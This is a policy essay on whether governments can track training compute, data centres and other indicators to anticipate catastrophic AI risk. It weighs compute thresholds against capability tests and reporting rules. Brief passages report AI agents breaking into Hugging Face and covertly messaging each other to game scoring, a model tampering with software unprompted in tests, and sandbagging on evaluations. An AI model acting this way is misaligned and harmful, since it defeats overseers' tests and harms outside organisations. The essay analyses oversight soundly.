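Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for anyone to check its training compute. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb is 6 × parameters × training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gave the same figure. The 6 comes from the work done on each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or another 4.

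If a company kept the model's size secret, officials could also estimate the compute from the hardware. Meta reported using about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. Each H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in this kind of work, and Meta said it achieved roughly 40 per cent of that speed. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds, the maximum speed and 0.4 gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 15 per cent, which hardly matters for a quantity that grows several-fold each year.

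The hardware method also gives an upper limit on the computation a developer could use for training. Researchers often count different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent efficiency, the whole site could repeat Llama 3.1's training in about 18 hours and Grok 4's in about ten days. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. In nine months, the site could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, 28 times as much.

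The owner, SpaceXAI, probably won't use the site that way, because operators divide large data centres among many jobs and customers. But an office could calculate the upper limit without the company's cooperation, then ask AISI whether it was ready to test a model of that size.

The same arithmetic shows why inference should be tracked separately. Inference takes only a third as much compute per token as training, so the compute that trained Llama 3.1 could process three times as many tokens as the training data, or about 47 trillion. In theory, that could run 500,000 AI agents for three months if each processed a million tokens a day. The real number would be lower because chips usually run less efficiently during inference. Still, a company that had finished training a model could use the same chips to run a very large number of AI researchers without changing the count of installed chips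 or the size of the largest training run.

### Why the figures need frequent updates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The plausible range is four to six times a year. Compute has grown because developers have used more chips at once, used better chips and trained for longer. The table shows how much the largest training run would grow between two readings at each rate.

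| Time between readings | 4 times a year | 5 times a year | 6 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 18 months | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 years | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| 10 years | 1 million | 10 million | 60 million |

The last two editions of the British risk register appeared 18 months apart. An official who relied on a compute figure from the first edition just before the second came out would have been using a number about eleven times too small. With quarterly readings, the error would be no more than about 50 per cent.

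The ten-year row extrapolates the trend over the time between two American assessments. It is not a forecast, because something would almost certainly stop the trend before then. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 trillion in ten years, most of the annual output of the United States.

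Growth in training compute may slow much sooner. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that developers could reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Over ten years, it would grow about 340,000-fold instead of 10-million-fold.

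The supply of chips sets another limit. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI imagines two leading developers that together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and keep growing at OpenAI's rate. Within five years they would have about 80 per cent, and after that they could grow only about as fast as the chip industry. Faster growth would require the world to spend far more on chips, and that spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

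A government can't know when these limits will take effect, so it needs regular figures to notice a slowdown as well as a surge. If growth fell to 50 per cent a year, ministers could reasonably schedule fewer assessments of this danger.

Public figures for the largest run may already be too old for this purpose. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the fivefold annual trend had continued, the largest run by November 2026 would have been more than eight times as large as Grok 4's, at roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed sharply or developers have trained larger models without publishing the details. The second seems more likely, but outsiders can't confirm it.

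### Where the compute is

Data centres are easier to follow than training runs. Epoch AI finds them through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

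About four in five of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so Colossus 2 may actually be ahead of New Carlisle. It already leads on computing power because its chips do more computation per watt. The exact order matters less to a risk committee than the growth. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it.

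Construction also gives officials time to prepare. A data centre of about a gigawatt takes roughly two years to build, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. An office could start recruiting now for testers of the 2028 models, although it couldn't tell from the building what those models would be.

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The United Nations panel reported that in 2025 the country had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, while China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. The panel counted machines regardless of what they were doing, so The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) overstated the finding when it described this as the compute that trains the most capable systems.

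China's share is harder to measure because a chip, its owner and its user can be in different countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's compute. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which estimates of smuggling don't cover.

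Where compute is located matters most to a government that wants to inspect a data centre, while who uses it is the best guide to who could train a dangerous model. The United States is far ahead in all the estimates, so a British or European office would mostly be tracking machines outside its jurisdiction. It could still track them from satellite images and trade records, since this needs less cooperation than testing an unreleased model.

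### What a risk committee could do with a rising series

A committee could decide in advance how much growth would trigger a new assessment. For example, Britain's AI Cabinet Committee could order one whenever the largest known training run used ten times as much compute as the largest known run at the previous assessment. At the current growth rate, this would happen about every 17 months, or every 15 to 20 months across the plausible range. If growth slowed, assessments would become less frequent. The United States could use a similar rule alongside the ten-year cycle, as nothing in the 2022 Act appears to stop the Secretary of Homeland Security from commissioning an update before 2033.

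The response should depend on which figure had risen. If many more companies were training large models, officials might check how well those companies protected the models from theft. If inference compute rose sharply, they might ask how hospitals and banks would cope if a major AI service failed. If one developer sharply increased the compute it spent on automated research, AISI could ask for an urgent meeting and test the developer's latest models for signs that people were losing control of them.

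A committee can reasonably bring forward an assessment on much weaker evidence than a regulator would need to delay a model's release. A developer that trains a model ten times larger than the last has not necessarily done anything wrong, and an early assessment does not accuse it of anything. To delay the release, a regulator would need a legal power and evidence about that particular model, which the company would expect a chance to dispute. A mistaken delay could cost the company months of sales, whereas an unnecessary early assessment would take up a few weeks of some officials' time.

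Whittlestone and Clark had this kind of early, limited action in mind when they wrote of tools with "a lighter touch than regulation". They also warned that a government might set up a measurement team whose figures never reached decision-makers, and advised starting with small projects that met a clear policy need. They expected private interests to fill the gap if governments did nothing, and feared the resulting measures would serve commercial purposes.

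Private researchers have filled much of the gap, and Epoch AI lets anyone reuse its data-centre figures for free, so a British pilot could start at little cost. Each quarter, AISI could send the officials who maintain the National Security Risk Assessment a two-page note on the six quantities, marking any it could not estimate. Those officials would then decide whether to ask the departments responsible for pandemics and cyberattacks to review their scores.

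## The case against relying on compute

All six quantities in such a note would be inputs to AI, but ministers need to know what AI can do and whom it might harm. Sceptics argue that the link between inputs and these outcomes is loose and keeps changing. If they are right, a government could track compute closely and still miss a dangerous model, or spend its time on harmless ones.

### Hooker's objections

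The best-known statement of this case is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). It calls laws that pick out models by their training compute "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker ran a research lab at Cohere, which develops language models. The company drew on her essay for its policy briefing *The Limits of Thresholds*, so the argument had commercial backing. Most of her reasons also apply to monitoring.

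Her main evidence was that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which had more than 22 times as many parameters. That comparison overstates the point, because compute also depends on the amount of training data, and Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, Llama still used only about a fifth as much compute as Falcon.

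Hooker attributed some gains in model performance to better data and better methods of improving a model after its main training. She also noted that a compute count does not reflect safety work. If two developers each use 10^25 FLOP and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, their compute counts are the same.

Her other objection was that researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities will come with more compute. Coding ability has improved quite predictably with scale, but many other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers also often have fewer than 100 models to study.

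### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied that Hooker had misjudged the measure's purpose. They accepted that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to mean fewer errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more danger, but none of these links is perfect. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with danger, the overall correlation would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in danger.

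However, a crude measure can be good enough for initial screening. Heim and Koessler wanted governments to use compute to choose which models to examine, and then to use tests of each model to decide what its developer must do. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full ecological assessment only if it does. Compute suits initial screening because officials can know it before a model exists.

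Both sides would use a filter to choose which models to examine, but they disagree about whether it should be based on compute alone. Hooker proposed examining the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. Nobody looks at the models a filter misses, so filtering by compute should be judged by whether a dangerous model could use little enough compute to be missed.

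Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They also thought that improvements made after a model's main training were unlikely to let it "skip multiple generations" and match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

### How much less compute the same ability needs

Improvements in algorithms steadily lower the compute needed to reach a given ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t FLOP in t years. The table shows the compute needed after two years, and how many H100 chips a developer would need to finish training in 90 days with the chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

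| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^26 | 32,500 |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,100 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 325 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 13 |

Officials could probably find a site with 32,500 chips, but they would struggle to notice 900 in a corner of an ordinary data centre, or 13, which would fit in a cupboard.

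Nobody knows which row of the table is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3, based on the price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is encouraging, although this last estimate measures the cost of running models, not of training them.

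More recent guesses are higher. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), put the gain at about 10 times a year, including improvements made after the main training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked only at developers reaching a level others had already reached, which is easier. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article thought 60 was too high for catching up and 3 was too low. Published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300.

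The estimates vary so much because companies often keep their training compute secret and because tests become too easy within a few years. Researchers also make doubtful assumptions. Ho's earlier method, for example, treated all developers as equally skilled at any given time, and he acknowledges that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than he calculated. Training models to do well on popular tests can also make progress look faster than it is.

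Some evidence favours compute tracking. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a very small training run and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. If this pattern holds, a group with 900 chips would gain less than the table implies, and the largest developers would gain most. But the researchers ran experiments of no more than 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale cannot easily explain that improvement, but better training data probably can.

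Efficiency gains would also undermine the rule suggested earlier, under which a tenfold rise in the compute used for the largest training run would trigger a new assessment. At the current growth rate, that rise takes about 17 months. If efficiency also tripled each year, the largest run at that point would be equivalent to one using 48 times as much compute at the original efficiency. If the largest run stopped growing, the rule would never trigger another assessment, even though efficiency gains alone would be equivalent to another tenfold increase in compute roughly every two years.

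Researchers call compute adjusted for efficiency "effective compute". Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it yet, because there is no agreed performance test for measuring it. An office could still report it as a range alongside the raw compute figure.

### When less training compute produced a better model

In 2025, OpenAI broke a years-long pattern in which the most advanced language models had, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* put it, "consistently been those trained with the most compute". GPT-5, released in August, was much better than GPT-4.5, released in February. Yet GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5's main training would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the growth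 in compute of earlier GPT models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures the improvement on a common scale. GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 points a year, so the difference was about a year of progress. This comparison slightly overstates GPT-5's advance, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than OpenAI's older o1 model, which scored 2.28.

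OpenAI achieved this by giving a smaller model more training after its main training run. In recent models, much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the compute used in the main run, because later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they considered relevant. An office that followed that advice now would leave out the part of training that OpenAI chose to expand, and outsiders have too little public data to estimate it.

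The GPT-5 case weakens the argument for using compute as a risk indicator more than the argument for using it as a filter. GPT-5 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so officials who examined every model above that level would have examined it. There is also no sign that GPT-4.5 used orders of magnitude more compute, so the case does not contradict the forecast about skipping generations. But a risk indicator has to move in the same direction as risk, and OpenAI's training compute fell while its models improved.

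Inference compute also weakens the link between training compute and ability. Heim and Koessler cite research in which enhancements after the main training were equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference scaling threatens the whole strategy of regulating by training compute, but adds that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it.

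It would be hard to fix the measure by adding inference compute, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model as well as on the model itself. For example, a student might ask a model a few short questions while a criminal group spends a million dollars using the same model on one problem.

### Copies that need little compute

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the compute. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the saving may be smaller for a leading model. The student's training run would not stand out to an office monitoring compute.

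Training the teacher model did require a large run, so monitoring compute can still give early warning that an ability is coming, but it is much worse at showing how far the ability has spread. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 within months of that model's release. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* presumes that R1 cost a fraction as much to develop. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI expected frontier abilities to become widely available in under a year.

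People can then adapt such a model with very little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute needed for fine-tuning, a short period of extra training for a particular purpose, at typically less than 1 per cent of that used in the main training. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, that is less than 10^23 FLOP.

A government could therefore track how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag shrank from twelve months to three, hospitals and banks would have nine fewer months to fix the weaknesses a new model exposed, even if nobody had trained a larger model.

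Some specialised models need little compute. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology generally use about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. A committee worried about engineered pandemics would learn little about these tools from the size of the largest language model.

### Testing abilities directly

Officials could avoid some of these problems by measuring what models can do. In September 2026 AISI reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release, with OpenAI's cyber safety filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra tampered with software that other organisations would install, although nobody had asked it to attack them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6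 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. Ministers can understand why that increase matters without knowing how compute is measured.

Such tests come later than compute figures and can miss things. A company could choose easy tests, or a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Tests can also become too easy. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. A 2026 report on automated AI research by IFP, an American think tank, estimates that this "time horizon" doubles roughly every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, but that figure predates a correction that lowered some recent results. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level. A model that could do a week's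 work might be hard to distinguish from one that could do two days' work.

Ho and colleagues get round this ceiling by combining many tests. They give each model m an ability C and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit the equation

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and gives 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. For example, on a test with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 2, GPT-4.5 would be expected to score 50 per cent and GPT-5 about 75 per cent. When models start to get full marks on one test, researchers can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

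A single scale hides differences between abilities. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index in September 2026, with 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Claude led by 167 to 164. An office concerned about AI speeding up AI research might care more about the software engineering score.

Measurements by different organisations can also conflict. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests showed a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Anthropic has better access to its own models than Epoch AI does, but also a greater stake in the results.

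### Measuring how much AI research AI does

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If roughly accurate, this is a more direct sign of the feedback loop AISI fears than any count of chips. However, Anthropic defined "led" itself and used its own models for the ratings.

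Outsiders have a cruder check. Epoch AI examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added work that would take very high effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. This measure covers only one product, and the rise could reflect OpenAI assigning better programmers to it, but a government can track it without asking the company for anything.

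Neither figure measures danger by itself. AI could do most of a laboratory's routine work without speeding up progress, so an office would want to compare these figures with test results. If both accelerated together, the case for an urgent review would be much stronger.

### An attack that a compute count would not have shown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. METR investigated the attack the following month and found that hundreds of the agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. They seem to have mainly been trying to work out how OpenAI would score the test.

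OpenAI did not need a new record-breaking training run for this to happen. The agents used inference compute, but the compute figures would have looked much the same for a test in which many agents stayed within bounds. Because OpenAI needed a good deal of compute to run hundreds of agents, officials could have learned from a count of it that a large incident was possible, but not whether one was under way.

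Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. So a reporting system that relied only on developers would have been slower than one that also took reports from victims.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The report defined advanced AI by its abilities, without any compute threshold. In the United States, IFP wants Congress to legislate on incident reporting.

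### A mixed set of indicators

Compute figures are available early but reveal little about how a system behaves. An office could use them for early warning and learn about behaviour from incident reports, which usually come too late to prevent the incidents they describe.

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it warns | How people could game it | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
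| Largest training run | Main input to new models | Often before release | Splitting a run, or leaving out later training | Developers and cloud companies; outsiders can estimate |
| Inference compute | How much AI is at work | During use | Moving work abroad or between providers | Developers and cloud companies |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Ability gained from the same compute | Usually after release | Training for the chosen test | Developers; researchers can estimate |
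| AISI's cyber tests | A specific dangerous ability | Before release, if AISI has access | Withholding a model, or sandbagging | AISI and developers |
| METR's time horizon | Length of tasks AI can complete | Around release | Training on similar tasks | METR |
| AI's share of AI research | Progress towards the feedback loop | While work is still private | Changing what counts as AI-led | Mostly developers |
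| Open-weight lag | Time before an ability spreads | Months before wide use, if the lag is stable | Tuning open models for public tests | Anyone who can run the tests |
| Incidents and near misses | Actual failures and misuse | After a failure, perhaps before a worse one | Not reporting, or calling a failure minor | Developers, victims and governments |

A single index, as Hooker suggests, can hide an important change in one indicator, though it would be convenient. If seven indicators stayed the same and the eighth doubled, an equally weighted index would rise by only 12.5 per cent. It would be safer to publish the eight separately and refer a sharp rise in any one of them to the relevant specialists.

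The table also shows that most of the other early indicators depend on a developer's cooperation, so compute is worth keeping as a measure. Hooker's evidence is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but the other seven measures don't replace it.

### False alarms

A fixed compute threshold will cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. A single team of testers that spent a month on each of the 165 would need almost 14 years. Most would probably turn out to be harmless, and officials might start to treat crossing the threshold as a formality.

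The problem with relying on compute has already appeared on a small scale in biology, where an American rule set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker found that one of them, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. She also found that developers could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

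A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of that run. But if the largest run grew fivefold a year, today's largest model would drop below the threshold in about 17 months. It would be no less dangerous, and many more people might have a copy.

Using several indicators also creates false alarms. Suppose each of the eight had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm every year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57 per cent. If officials waited for warnings from two indicators, the chance would fall to about 19 per cent, but they could miss a danger that appears in only one of them, as the Hugging Face attack might have done. A sensible compromise would be to require two warnings before acting on a rise in compute or test scores,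 but to investigate any serious incident at once.

### When the indicator becomes a target

Hooker invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Companies that want to avoid attention would try to keep their figures low, while governments might try to raise theirs. If an official series showed the United States far ahead of China in computing power, ministers in both countries could treat it as a ranking and spend more on chips, which would add to the risk the series was meant to warn about.

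Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and this supposed "missile gap" strengthened demands for a larger arsenal. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the gap did not exist, and this better measurement reduced the fear that poor measurement had fed.

The same figures on AI can be used for both safety and rivalry. IFP's proposals include ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing power abroad, as well as stricter controls on chip exports to extend the American lead. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing test results on AI ability, or figures on effective compute, could reveal a company's technical progress and intensify competition.

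Secrecy would not solve the problem, because each government would have to guess at the others' progress and might assume the worst. A risk office could publish world totals and trends with margins of error but leave out national rankings. It could give equal emphasis to figures that no country gains prestige by raising, such as the number of serious incidents.

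## How a government could obtain compute figures

A risk office that wanted to publish compute totals would need to get the figures from developers or from the companies that run the data centres, or estimate them from outside. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the training compute of any of their leading 2026 models, and the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is still Grok 4's, from 2025.

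### Developers, data-centre operators and outside estimates

Developers have the best information about how much compute they use. A company can count the operations it used to train a model, including any later reinforcement learning, and it can give a figure before training starts because it has to reserve the chips. But a company may have reasons to understate the figure, and officials can't request figures from developers they don't know about.

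Cloud companies and other data-centre operators know how many chips each customer used and for how long. They often don't know what the chips were doing, since a customer could use the same 40,000 chips to train a model or to answer users' questions. If a developer rents equally from three cloud companies, each company sees only a third of the developer's compute. When a developer owns its data centre, as SpaceXAI does, the operator's records are the developer's own, so they are not an independent check.

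When the two sets of records are independent, officials can compare them. Suppose a developer reports a single training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. At 40 per cent efficiency, that would take about 40,000 H100 chips. If the operator's records showed 200,000 chips over the same period, enough for about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer must have used the rest for research, for customers or for an unreported run, and officials could ask which.

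A government can make outside estimates without anyone's cooperation, but each kind leaves something out. Chip sales figures don't show who ends up using the chips, and export licences don't even show that a sale took place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released that month. The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped. An analyst who counted approvals as deliveries would have wrongly placed all of those chips in China.

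Power use is a rough guide to a site's computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 50 megawatts would run about 38,000 of them. At Colossus 2, which has newer chips, the same power supplies the equivalent of about 79,000 H100s. Satellite images help most with large new buildings and are little use for finding a few thousand chips in rented space. None of these sources shows how much of a site's capacity went into training, so a government needs the developer's own records to find that out.

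### The American order of 2023

President Biden tried to get figures from both developers and operators. His order of 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register printed as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very capable general-purpose models. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the thresholds were:

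- 10^26 operations to train a model
- 10^23 operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences
- for a cluster in a single data centre, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits a second.

About 100,000 H100s would reach the cluster threshold at the precision typically used in training. Running at 40 per cent efficiency, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. But a developer with 32,500 H100s could complete the same run in 90 days without owning a reportable cluster, so the government also needed a threshold for models.

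Biden's order also covered foreigners who rented American computers. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, he said that cloud companies would have to keep records and report on foreign customers.

For the reports from developers and cluster owners, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information about whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed regular reports, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). They would have worked as follows:

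1. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
4. If it had nothing further to report, it would confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

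A company planning to start a large run in September would have had to tell the government by 15 April, giving it the early warning that supporters of compute monitoring want.

The proposed questions covered training plans, protection against theft, possession of the model's parameters and safety test results. They didn't cover the exact size of each run, though the bureau could have asked for it. Without that figure, a risk office would have learned how many runs exceeded 10^26 operations but not whether the largest had used two or twenty times that amount.

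The bureau also proposed raising the connection speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one place. Developers who joined several data centres into one large computer would then have had to report it.

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as unfinished in November. There is no sign that Commerce completed it before President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The January 2024 survey therefore seems to be the only compulsory federal collection of this kind.

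Even if completed, the rule would have served a different purpose from a catastrophic-risk assessment. Commerce wanted to know whether defence manufacturers could obtain advanced models and rely on them. It also proposed to ask about biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but not to send the answers to the officials who write the assessment under the 2022 Act.

### The Senate bill that came closest

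The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Senator Mitt Romney's lapsed U.S. Senate bill, would have made one office responsible for risk assessment and compute reporting. The AI Safety Review Office would have studied new and unforeseen risks from advanced AI and reported to Congress every two years. It would also have received reports from data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second. It could have forbidden the release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the developer had not done enough to reduce its dangers.

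The bill required little detail in the compute reports. A data centre's owner had to give only the centre's location and the owner's name. Developers had to report on their safety tests and computer security, but not their training totals. Chip sellers and cloud companies had to collect the names, locations and ultimate owners of foreign customers, and report transactions that might threaten national security. With this information, the office could have drawn a good map of large data centres, but it would still have had to estimate what the centres contained.

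The bill directed the office to coordinate with several departments, including Homeland Security. An official there preparing the ten-yearly assessment could easily have asked for the map, but the office would not have had to provide it.

### Federal powers in December 2026

No federal law or order now in force appears to require developers to report their training compute regularly. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Officials use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models qualify. Testing abilities meets Hooker's objection to judging models by compute, but it produces no compute figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

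The Commerce Department can still learn about some computing power abroad through export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips had been renting them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. A rule that Commerce issued on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or other countries under American arms embargoes.

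This unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In 90 days, that many could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent efficiency, so the rule applies to much smaller users than Biden's order would have.

Suppliers must find out whether a foreign data centre's customers have owners in the restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the bureau expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks. Operators already providing such remote access need a licence within 90 days, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Their applications should give Commerce useful figures for part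 of the world's compute, but those figures would not cover an American developer training a model in Texas for its own use.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests it doubted that it already had this authority.

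A president could probably repeat the 2024 survey without a new law, as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force. Trump has been willing to use the Act, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* shows. But the next president could end the survey.

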